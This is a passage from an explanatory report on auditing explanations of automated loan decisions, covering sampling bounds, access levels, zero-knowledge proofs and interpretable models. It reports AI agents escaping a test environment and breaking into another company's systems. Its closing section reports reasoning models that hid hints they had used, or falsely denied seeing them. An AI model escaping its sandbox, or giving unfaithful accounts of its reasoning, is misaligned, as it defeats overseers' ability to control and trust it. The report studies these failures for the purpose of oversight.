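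The auditor needs several cases in the same region, even if the sample contains many regions. Suppose γ is 30%, and the auditor finds only one further case per region. Each of lender A's explanations is wrong for 20% of its region, so none is bad. Half of lender B's explanations are each wrong for 40% of their region and the other half are perfect, so half are bad. For both lenders, the rule fails for 20% of the further cases, so the auditor cannot tell them apart. With two further cases per region, the rule fails for both cases in 4% of lender A's regions and 8% of lender B's, so the auditor can begin to tell the lenders apart.

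### How many decisions the auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the audit works if the number of decisions is at least about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε₂ is the acceptable error in the reported share of bad explanations. The other tolerance, ε₁, allows for explanations close to the threshold: the auditor may count an explanation either way if its local loss is between γ(1 − ε₁) and γ(1 + ε₁).

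They also prove a lower bound, which applies to every auditing method. For any method and any small λ, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time if the number of decisions is no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The explanations can be as simple as the lender's "we refuse people who earn between 30,000 and 40,000 euros and have missed a payment". The proof extends the example of lenders A and B by constructing models that look the same until the auditor has enough cases in a single region.

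When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so if the smallest region covers half as many people, the auditor needs about twice as many decisions.

For example, if a region covers 1% of applicants, an auditor needs about 5,000 decisions to expect 50 cases in it. A guarantee about the lender's explanations as a whole requires far more decisions. Suppose γ is 10%, explanations that are wrong for 5% to 15% of their region may count as good or bad, and the auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The full formula in the proof then gives about 3.7 million decisions. Its constants are conservative, so a real audit might need fewer, but the number is discouraging even for regions as large as 1% of applicants.

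### The three spheres

Regions can be much smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with artificial data split equally among three nested spheres with almost the same radius. The model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone on the other two.

A LIME-type explanation has to use a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which approves everyone on one side of a flat cut. With only two features, the spheres would be circles and the cut a straight line. If the region is large, the circles curve away from the line and the rule gets many cases wrong. The line can separate the circles in a region small enough that their arcs are almost straight, but such a region contains very little of the data.

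For a case on the outer sphere, any such explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. The proof assumes at least five features.

| Features | Most of the data that a reasonably accurate explanation can cover | Decisions needed to expect one further case in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 81 |
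| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 1.16 billion |

With 20 features, an auditor would therefore need over a billion decisions to expect even one further case, and one is not enough.

The example is deliberately awkward. With 20 features, the outer sphere's radius is less than a millionth larger than the middle one's, so the model changes its decision over tiny differences. The toy formula, by contrast, is a weighted sum, so one linear rule describes it correctly for everyone, and would still do so if the lender added another 17 inputs. Having many features makes an audit difficult only if simple rules stop working a short distance from the applicant.

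Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect this to happen with images, but they infer it from published examples rather than from measurements. They consider Anchors auditable for tables with few features, which is encouraging for simple loan models. They still conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy, and they call for auditors with stronger access. When the regions are large, though, the upper bound implies that such a group could estimate how many of the explanations are inaccurate.

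The bounds also assume that the auditor receives random cases. A regulator who can submit test applications could create 50 variations on one applicant instead of waiting for 58 billion decisions to produce 50 similar people. But the invented applicants might be unrealistic, so the share of errors among them could differ from the local loss, which concerns real applicants.

A lender can pass the audit and still mislead people. Suppose it tells the original applicant, "We refuse people with your income and payment record if they have lived at their address for less than four years." This explanation is correct for everyone in the region, so the local loss is zero, but it gives the applicant no reason to check whether the missed payment was theirs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

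The definition excludes SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values. A letter that attributes −1.5 points to a missed payment does not state a rule or specify who else it applies to.

### Explanations that several people share

An auditor can test some of these explanations by looking for people who received the same one. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures. *Consistency* is the chance that two people with the same explanation received the same decision. *Sufficiency* is the chance that an applicant received the same decision as another person to whom the applicant's explanation also applies, even if that person's letter gave a different reason.

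For loans, sufficiency is a more useful measure than consistency. If a lender sends explanations only to people it refuses, everyone with the same explanation has received the same decision, so consistency is perfect even if the lender picks its reasons at random. To measure sufficiency, the auditor would take a reason such as "you earn less than 40,000 euros" and check whether the lender approved anyone who earns less than that. The auditor cannot test a vaguer reason, such as "insufficient income", this way because nobody can tell which applicants it applies to.

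Both measures need explanations that apply to more than one person in the sample, so more distinct explanations require more decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with decision trees that served as both the model and its explanation, so the correct result was always 100%. With 64 possible explanations, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. With 2,048, they needed 4,300 cases just to get an estimate of 90%.

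If every explanation is unique, verification is impossible. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can look the same in every finite sample even though one has perfect consistency and sufficiency and the other scores only 50% on both. A lender that tailors each letter to its recipient may therefore make its explanations more useful but harder to check.

SHAP shows the value and the limits of the approach. Its contributions add up to the difference between a person's score and a fixed baseline. Two people with identical contributions must therefore have the same score and the same decision, which makes consistency perfect by construction. But exact contributions rarely repeat, and on American census data the estimated consistency was only 0.02. Rounding the contributions coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95. An auditor who didn't know how SHAP works might have concluded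 from the 0.02 estimate that it was unfaithful, when the sample was too small to tell.

The results also depend on the people being assessed. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent method in one group and SHAP in the other. An audit of a lender's explanations for existing customers may therefore be a poor guide to its explanations for new ones.

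### Pooling letters

Campaigners could ask people to send in their letters. They would need to hear from approved applicants as well as refused ones, because a refusal looks suspicious only if someone similar was approved. Approved applicants may have received no explanation and have little reason to take part. Volunteers are also not a random sample, so the guarantees of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg would not apply.

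Researchers can sometimes avoid relying on volunteers. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study of Uber's surge pricing that used 43 accounts to imitate customers. Imitating loan applicants would be harder, since lenders check identity and income.

Even a large collection of explanations may reveal little about a complex model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the model might treat other people more than the decision alone does. They prove that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable (roughly, smooth) function, and that SHAP explanations are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any size. Both results hold for any finite number of explanations.

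The same methods become informative once people know that the model is simple enough. Suppose the lender tells the original applicant that an income of 50,000 euros would have given a score of 9, enough for approval. If the model could be arbitrarily complex, it might still refuse someone who earns 50,100. But if the applicant also knows that the score never changes by more than one point per 5,000 euros of income, any income between 45,000 and 55,000 euros must be enough. The applicant has to take this limit on trust unless someone has checked the model.

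A simple model also helps people who pool their letters to look for cherry-picked counterfactuals. This search is almost always infeasible with more complex models, but if a lender claims to use a weighted sum, contradictions among the letters can show that the claim is false. Hinns and colleagues point out that banks have long used such simple models for retail lending, although no law requires them to.

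### When the auditor can choose the questions

A regulator can often learn more by choosing the cases. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who submits invented cases and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model ever uses a particular input, such as sex. The paper assumes at first that the operator answers truthfully.

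If the model is a weighted sum with a threshold, one counterfactual is enough to reveal the ratio of the weights, provided it is the closest one by straight-line distance. The shortest way to reach the threshold changes each input in proportion to its weight. For the original applicant, the closest counterfactual is the impossible one with 0.57 missed payments. It raises income by 2,857 euros, lowers missed payments by 0.43 and adds 0.14 years at the address. In the formula's units, these changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 1, the same as the weights. If the lender also gave weight to age, the counterfactual would include a different age.

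This counterfactual would be useless as advice, but it is ideal for an audit. "Four years at your address would have been enough" is good advice, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about the other weights. A regulator might therefore want a different counterfactual from the one the lender sends to applicants.

Without explanations, the auditor would have to reconstruct the formula from decisions alone. This takes a number of questions proportional to *d* log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of inputs and ε is the accuracy the auditor wants.

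Other explanations save the auditor less work. An Anchors explanation can be truthful but cover only people who are further from the threshold than the applicant, which does not help the auditor locate the threshold. Yadav and colleagues therefore found that Anchors explanations have no benefit in the worst case, but typical ones more than halved the number of questions needed on the census data.

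For a decision tree, the explanation was the list of questions the tree asked about each person. If sex is on the list, the auditor has the answer. If not, the auditor changes something else about the person so that the tree asks different questions. The table compares this strategy with submitting random pairs that differ only in sex. The numbers are averages over 1,000 runs, and the ranges cover trees of three sizes.

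| Data | Questions with explanations | Questions with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 9 to 11 | 160 to 299 |
| Credit card default | 17 to 54 | 176 to 905 |

### When the answers may be false

These savings disappear if the auditor cannot rely on the explanations. Yadav and colleagues consider an operator that gives true decisions but may lie about the reasons. The auditor can submit a counterfactual and easily confirm that it changes the decision. Confirming that it is the closest one is much harder, because the auditor has to search for a closer one, and for some types of model that search is computationally very difficult.

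An Anchors explanation includes a claim such as "the model makes the same decision for 95% of the people in this region". An auditor needs up to 738 cases from the region to check that percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. Without explanations, the auditor could submit random pairs that differ only in sex. If sex changes the decision in 5% of pairs, 59 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring Anchors explanations when the operator is likely to lie. Bordt and colleagues similarly advise examiners to test the decisions directly.

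The operator may also give the auditor false decisions, by answering every question with a different model from the one it uses on real applicants. The auditor cannot detect this from the answers alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the operator give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's questions.

An operator that recognises an auditor's questions could also falsify just a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the operator answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones will count. To deceive the auditor, the operator would then have to falsify many more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

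## Checking explanations with access to the model, or with a proof instead

An auditor who can only ask questions has to trust that the operator answers with the model it uses on real applicants. Access to the model and the operator's records reduces the need for that trust. Operators often resist giving this access, so some researchers have worked on an alternative where the operator keeps the model secret and sends a mathematical proof with each decision.

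### What each kind of access can confirm

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call query access "black-box" and distinguish it from two stronger kinds. With *white-box* access, an auditor can see a model's parameters and internal calculations. With *outside-the-box* access, an auditor can see related material such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

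The five claims behind an explanation concern the model, the data, faithfulness, selection and usefulness to the applicant. Different records help with different claims.

| What the auditor sees | What it helps to confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The explanation matches the model | Whether this model made the decision |
| Code | Which filters run before or after the model, and how the software selects an explanation | Whether this code was running on the day |
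| Training data | Why the model learned a criterion, and whether the data behind it were sound | Almost everything about an individual decision |
| Decision logs | Which version of the model decided, with which data, and whether anyone overrode it | Whether the log is genuine and the data are true |

None of these records shows whether the applicant can use the explanation.

An auditor learns the most by combining them. Suppose the toy lender's log for the refused applicant lists an income of 35,000 euros, one missed payment, two years at the address, the version of the formula and a score of 6. The auditor can run that version on those inputs and should get 6 again. If the log shows that a fraud filter had already stopped the application, the letter about the score is misleading even though the arithmetic is right. If it shows that the software found three counterfactuals and sent only the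 one about the address, the auditor can ask why.

Code reveals less than people tend to assume. The Heartbleed security flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error, yet it went unnoticed for two years in open-source software that anyone could read. Code can also behave differently from one run to the next. Programs that use random numbers often take their starting value from the clock, so an auditor with all the code still cannot reproduce a LIME explanation unless the log includes that value. The operator can also edit the log, since it is an ordinary file.

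### What queries miss

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough to audit a model. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanation methods that rely only on queries often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision.

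Queries can also reveal a fault but can't rule one out without further assumptions, because nobody can try every input. Suppose the toy lender secretly refuses anyone who earns exactly 41,370 euros. An auditor could submit thousands of test applications without trying that income, but would notice the rule immediately when reading the formula.

Reading a neural network's parameters is much harder, and Casper and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet know how to analyse large models thoroughly. But an auditor can learn something from a model's internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. If nothing in its internal values distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against such tailoring than a set of sample conversations. An auditor could check in the same way whether a loan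 model represents applicants' sex. Finding that it does would prove less than finding that it doesn't, since a model can represent a fact without using it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a useful audit needs at least query access. Queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system, work for any type of model and let the auditor test cases that have not come up yet. The results reflect how the system behaves in practice only if the operator answers queries with the system it really uses, so Cen and Alur go too far in calling this guaranteed.

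### How much access an audit needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much access helps auditors. It simulates audits, varying how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make and how large a neural network the auditor can train to analyse the answers.

In one audit, researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between their average predictions for two groups of people, then tested how well an auditor could estimate each gap. Access to the models' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's network was large enough. The gap is a property of the models' outputs, so seeing more outputs gives a better estimate.

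In another audit, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer for a different person. In a toy version, a lender should report that it refused an applicant who scored 6, two points below the threshold. To look generous, it instead reports a similar applicant's score of 10, two points above the threshold.

The researchers measured how well the auditor could tell honest answers from swapped ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only "approve" or "refuse" stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average. Of the model's three internal layers, the one nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle one added almost nothing. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

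The toy formula suggests why the layer nearest the input helps. Many people could have a score of 10. But if the lender must show the points for each input and reports 9, 0 and 1 for someone who earns 35,000 euros, an auditor who has seen other people with that income get 7 points will notice the mismatch.

Extra queries could not always make up for missing access. When detecting lies by large language models, the auditor scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers. Even with full access, detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

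The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each, and the auditor's network learned from about a thousand models with known right answers, a collection that a real auditor doesn't have. The cheating developer also never faked the internal values. Goyal and colleagues expect faking them to be harder than faking an answer, but not impossible. The exact figures will therefore not carry over to a bank, but the general lesson probably will. A regulator who suspects discrimination should ask for many answers, and one who suspects false answers should ask to see inside the model.

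Auditors rarely set the conditions under which they get access to a model or a proof. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

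Operators worry that auditors will leak their models, but safeguards can reduce that risk. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the operator's servers without being able to copy the parameters. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one, or work at the operator's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already see confidential records under contracts and rules on conflicts of interest. Data protection authorities and courts in the EU can also examine trade secrets that the applicant may not see.

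### When the operator does not have the records

An operator may be willing to open its records but lack the ones needed to check an explanation. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that a decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources and business rules that belong to different companies. The company that owes the explanation may control only the last link. Its software often logs what it sent to an outside AI service and what came back, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

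Suppose the toy lender rents its formula from a supplier. It refuses the applicant in May with a score of 6. In June, the supplier changes the penalty for a missed payment from three points to two, and neither company keeps the old version. When the applicant complains in September, the lender runs the file again and gets a score of 7. It explains that the missed payment took off two points and that three years at the address would have been enough. Both statements are honest but wrong about the May decision, when the missed payment took off three points and the applicant would have needed four years.

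The lender could avoid this by recording the version with each decision and requiring the supplier to keep old versions for as long as people can complain. A small lender may have little power to demand that of a large supplier. The AI Act's documentation duties for suppliers do not apply yet.

### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks operators should avoid the problem by using interpretable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that complex models are necessarily more accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, the secret program that scores American defendants. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as the following rules, which a computer found in under a minute:

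1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The software that found these rules looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

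If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point.

A short model is easy to explain and gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with the toy formula's three entries. People can also see what a readable model leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. And people can object to what a readable model contains, for example that the first rule above treats young men more harshly than young women with the same record.

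The evidence is mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were somewhat less accurate than complex ones, and a study of public policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven datasets, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, scored only 0.015 higher than the better of two simple models on two datasets, but 0.19 higher on another. The paper's own interpretable neural network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from using older, simple models.

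Complex models have also improved since Rudin wrote. TabArena is a benchmark of 51 datasets in table form, like most lending data. Its top models are now large neural networks trained in advance to handle any table. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1904 for one of them, Seldon, compared with 1000 for XGBoost with its default settings. The ratings work as in chess, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, so a gap of 904 means about 180. But the rating counts wins and ignores their size. A model that was a tenth of a percentage point better on every dataset would have a very high rating, and a lender might reasonably decide that the difference was not worth the secrecy.

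Rudin proposes two laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker law seems easier to enforce, but a lender could compare its black box with a badly built interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the kind of task that includes approving or refusing loans. A regulator should therefore ask for results from several methods. This takes work, since Billa and colleagues also found that the methods that search for the simplest models take much longer to train.

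Rudin admits that companies have a financial reason to resist, because nobody would pay a licence fee for each use of a four-line model that anyone can copy. She suggests that public bodies or charities could pay once for a good model and publish it.

### A readable model may not be the one in use

If the toy lender publishes its formula, applicants can check their own decisions without an auditor. A 62-year-old who is refused despite a score of 10 can see that something outside the formula affected the decision. This is much more useful than a letter that gives only a reason.

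But people can detect a false formula only when it gives the wrong decision for them. Suppose the lender publishes the first formula but secretly uses the second, which gives more weight to years at the address. Both formulas refuse the original applicant. In its letter, the lender gives the missed payment as the main reason, although the address counted far more. The applicant would notice only after removing the missed payment, which was a stranger's, from the file, because the published formula would then approve the loan while the secret one would still refuse it.

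A lender could also publish a formula and let clerks override it. To detect this, an auditor would need the decision logs and some assurance that nobody had edited them.

### Transparency as a score

Operators might want a certificate that they are transparent. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, which covers autonomous systems ranging from robots to software that recommends loans. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped draft the standard and wanted assessors to be able to test transparency. Their paper, *IEEE P7001*, describes a draft that sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

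The table lists the draft's levels for investigators, which the draft illustrates with robots, and gives a rough equivalent of each for the toy lender. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | Requirement for a robot | Equivalent for the toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot | A copy of each application as it arrived |
| 2 | A dated log of sensor readings, commands and movements | A dated log of inputs and decisions |
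| 3 | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions | The log also shows each step, such as the fraud check and the score |
| 4 | The log includes the reasons for those decisions | The log shows the points for each input |
| 5 | Investigators get tools to visualise the log | Auditors get software for searching the log |

For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?". The lender's refusal letter would count towards level 3, and a tool for what-if questions would count towards level 4.

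An assessor assigns a level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot teddy bear called RoboTED. It gets level 2 for investigators because it has a data logger, and level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up.

This helps establish what an operator discloses, but it does not confirm that the disclosures are true. A lender could blame every refusal on a non-existent income threshold and still have a function that answers "why?" and a log that records reasons. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, so such a lender would not comply, but none of the levels above gives the assessor a way to discover the dishonesty. The assessor would have to rerun the model on entries from the log and compare the results. The levels for safety certifiers come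 closer to allowing this check, because the higher ones can require source code and everything needed to repeat the manufacturer's own tests.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a lender could comply by providing a user manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that it would be misleading to claim compliance alone, and that operators should give the level for each group. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a related certification programme that awards public marks, which makes it more important for people to know whether the assessor scored the disclosure or checked it.

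### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can confirm some of these things without giving anyone access. It needs two tools.

A *commitment* fixes the lender's formula without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. The lender puts the formula through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the lender cannot later find a different formula that produces the same string, even one that differs by a single weight.

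A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, hides them behind their back, and either swaps them or does not. When the friend shows them again, you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still does not know which is red.

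The lender's proof would be a string of data that the applicant's software can check. An honest lender can always convince the applicant, a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so, and the applicant learns nothing about the formula except that the statement is true.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using these tools to oversee automated decisions. Their *Accountable Algorithms* describes a protocol in which a decision-maker commits to its rules and then proves facts about how it applied them, which gives courts and legislatures evidence they can use. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* calls the result an audit log whose integrity anyone can verify. Most importantly, the protocol guarantees that every decision followed the same policy, even if the policy is secret.

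Commitments can also protect logs from editing. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses them in a record-keeping system that prevents governments that access encrypted data under secret rules from back-dating their records. A lender could also publish a commitment to its log every evening. It could still record something false during the day, but it could not rewrite the entry after someone complained.

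### A proof for the loan model

Kroll's protocol concerned decisions. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extended the approach to explanations. Their example is also a bank that refuses a loan, and the explanation method is LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the applicant. With the toy formula, the protocol would work like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its weights, 2, −3 and 1. The general form of the model is public, so everyone knows that it is a weighted sum with a threshold of 8.
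2. It also fixes LIME's settings, such as the number of variations and the width of the neighbourhood, and commits to a secret random number.
3. The applicant sends their data and a random number of their own.
4. The lender calculates the score of 6 and refuses.
5. It adds the two random numbers and uses the result to generate the variations on the applicant. It runs the model on each of them and finds the weighted sum that fits best.
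6. It sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights by the declared method.
7. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The random numbers stop the lender from trying many starting points and picking the explanation it likes best. The lender commits to its number before it sees the applicant's, so neither side can control the result.

Proving every step of a calculation is slow, so Yadav and colleagues prove some steps indirectly. For instance, when the lender has to find the best weighted sum, it supplies its solution and a lower limit on the error of any solution. If its solution's error is 10.02 and the limit is 10.00, the error must be within 0.02 of the best possible. The lender therefore doesn't have to prove how it found the solution.

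The tests used three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and random forests of five or six decision trees. LIME used 300 variations and reported the five most important inputs. For the neural networks, the lender needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant could check it in about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes, smaller than a small photograph.

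LIME's explanation can be empty when the neighbourhood is narrow, so Yadav and colleagues also tried a version that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its explanations were as faithful or more so, but a proof took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17.

These times are practical for a single refusal. At 1.17 minutes each, 10,000 proofs would take the researchers' server about eight days, which would be manageable for a bank. However, the neural networks had only a few hundred parameters. They also had to use rounded numbers, which lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. The proofs would apply to a lender's real decisions only if the lender made them with the rounded model.

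The protocol is also worse at keeping simple models secret. It guarantees that the proof reveals nothing beyond the decision and the explanation, but for the toy formula, the LIME explanation itself reveals the weights.

### What the proof does not cover

A valid proof shows that the committed model refuses this applicant, but it does not rule out that something else would have refused them too. If a fraud filter had already rejected the application, the lender could still run the model, get a refusal and send a valid proof. The lender would be caught only if the model approved the application. The lender could also use different models for different applicants by giving them different commitments, unless it has to publish a single commitment publicly.

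The proof guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly, but a correctly computed LIME explanation may still describe the model badly. Yadav and colleagues say that explanations also need to be faithful, stable and hard to manipulate, and that their system addresses none of these requirements. A lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, then commit to that model, and its proofs would still be valid.

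One defence is for the lender to prove how it trained the model. An early system of this kind, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was meant to give auditors the answers they would get from white-box access while keeping the model secret. Its developers had not yet extended it beyond logistic regression, a simple method that also relies on a weighted sum. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides proofs of training for XGBoost, which is much closer to what lenders might use. The lender commits to a dataset and a model, and proves that the stated training procedure produces that model from that dataset. This would rule out secret additions to the procedure, such as a reward for innocent-looking explanations. But the lender could still commit to a dataset that reflects past discrimination or that it made up.

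*Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates limits that are guaranteed to contain a neural network's exact Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. An auditor with the model could use these limits to catch a lender whose figures were wrong. However, the limits apply to one definition of an unknown input, so a lender could still defend different figures by using another definition. Unlike *Verified SHAP*, *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, for a score based on Shapley values that measures how much each training example is worth. This score could help settle what a data supplier deserves, but it would not explain why a lender refused an applicant.

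The most serious gap for the original applicant is that the proof doesn't show whether the data are correct. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger, the lender can still validly prove that it applied the right formula to one missed payment and got 6, even though the refusal is a mistake. A credit bureau could digitally sign the data it supplies, and the lender could then prove that it had used them unchanged. But the bureau would have signed the stranger's payment too, and the applicant would still have to see the file to find the error.

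## Whether language models report their own reasons truthfully

An operator can also use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write explanations. The lender might use one to assess applications and explain those decisions, or only to write letters explaining another system's decisions. In both cases, the applicant gets fluent prose instead of a list of numbers, and fluent prose is easy to mistake for a true account.

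A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, each chosen to fit what came before. If it refuses the toy applicant and then explains why, the explanation is new text written after the decision. The model's training data contained many explanations, so it can write a convincing sentence about an income of 35,000 euros whether or not that income caused the refusal.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is more likely to be true than an explanation written afterwards, because the model's answer depends partly on the text before it. A model that writes "7 − 3 + 2 = 6" and then refuses may have used the sum. But the answer also depends on the rest of the input and on internal calculations that never appear as text, so the sum may have had no effect.

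### The hint test

A complex model comes with no list of its true reasons, so the hint test plants one:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Work out the share of these cases in which the written reasoning mentions the hint.

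Suppose a language model approves ten loan applications. An auditor then resubmits each one with the note "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and the model refuses five.

| | Mentions the manager | Does not mention the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a refusal | 2 | 3 |
| Still approved | 4 | 1 |

The reasoning mentions the manager in 2 of the 5 refusals, for a score of 40%. In the other three, it might give a low income or a short time at the address as the reason, although the model had approved the same people with the same data a moment earlier. The four approvals that mention the manager don't count, because the note did not change those decisions. Including all ten cases would inflate the score to 60%.

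Language models often give different answers to the same question, so one of the five answers might have changed even without the note. Excluding that case would change the score from 40% to 50% if its reasoning didn't mention the manager, or to 25% if it did. The auditor should therefore also repeat the original question several times to see how often the answer changes on its own. Even then, five cases are too few, since 2 out of 5 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

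Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a text mentions the hint. The model that Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

### What the tests found

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models towards wrong answers, for example by showing them sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these biases reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

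In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models that write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a worse failure than leaving out a hint. In earlier tests, some reasoning models falsely wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint.

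*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes tests that alter the reasoning itself, by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake. If someone changes "7 − 3 + 2 = 6" to "7 − 3 + 2 = 9" and the model still refuses the loan, the refusal did not depend on the written total. Larger models often produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones, and reasoning was also less faithful on easier addition problems. This may be because a capable model can often reach the answer without the text.

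*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by looking for contradictions between a model's answers. For instance, an auditor could ask a model whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and then whether B is a better risk than A. If the model answers yes both times, with a sensible argument for each, at least one argument is a rationalisation. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

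### Leaving a reason out

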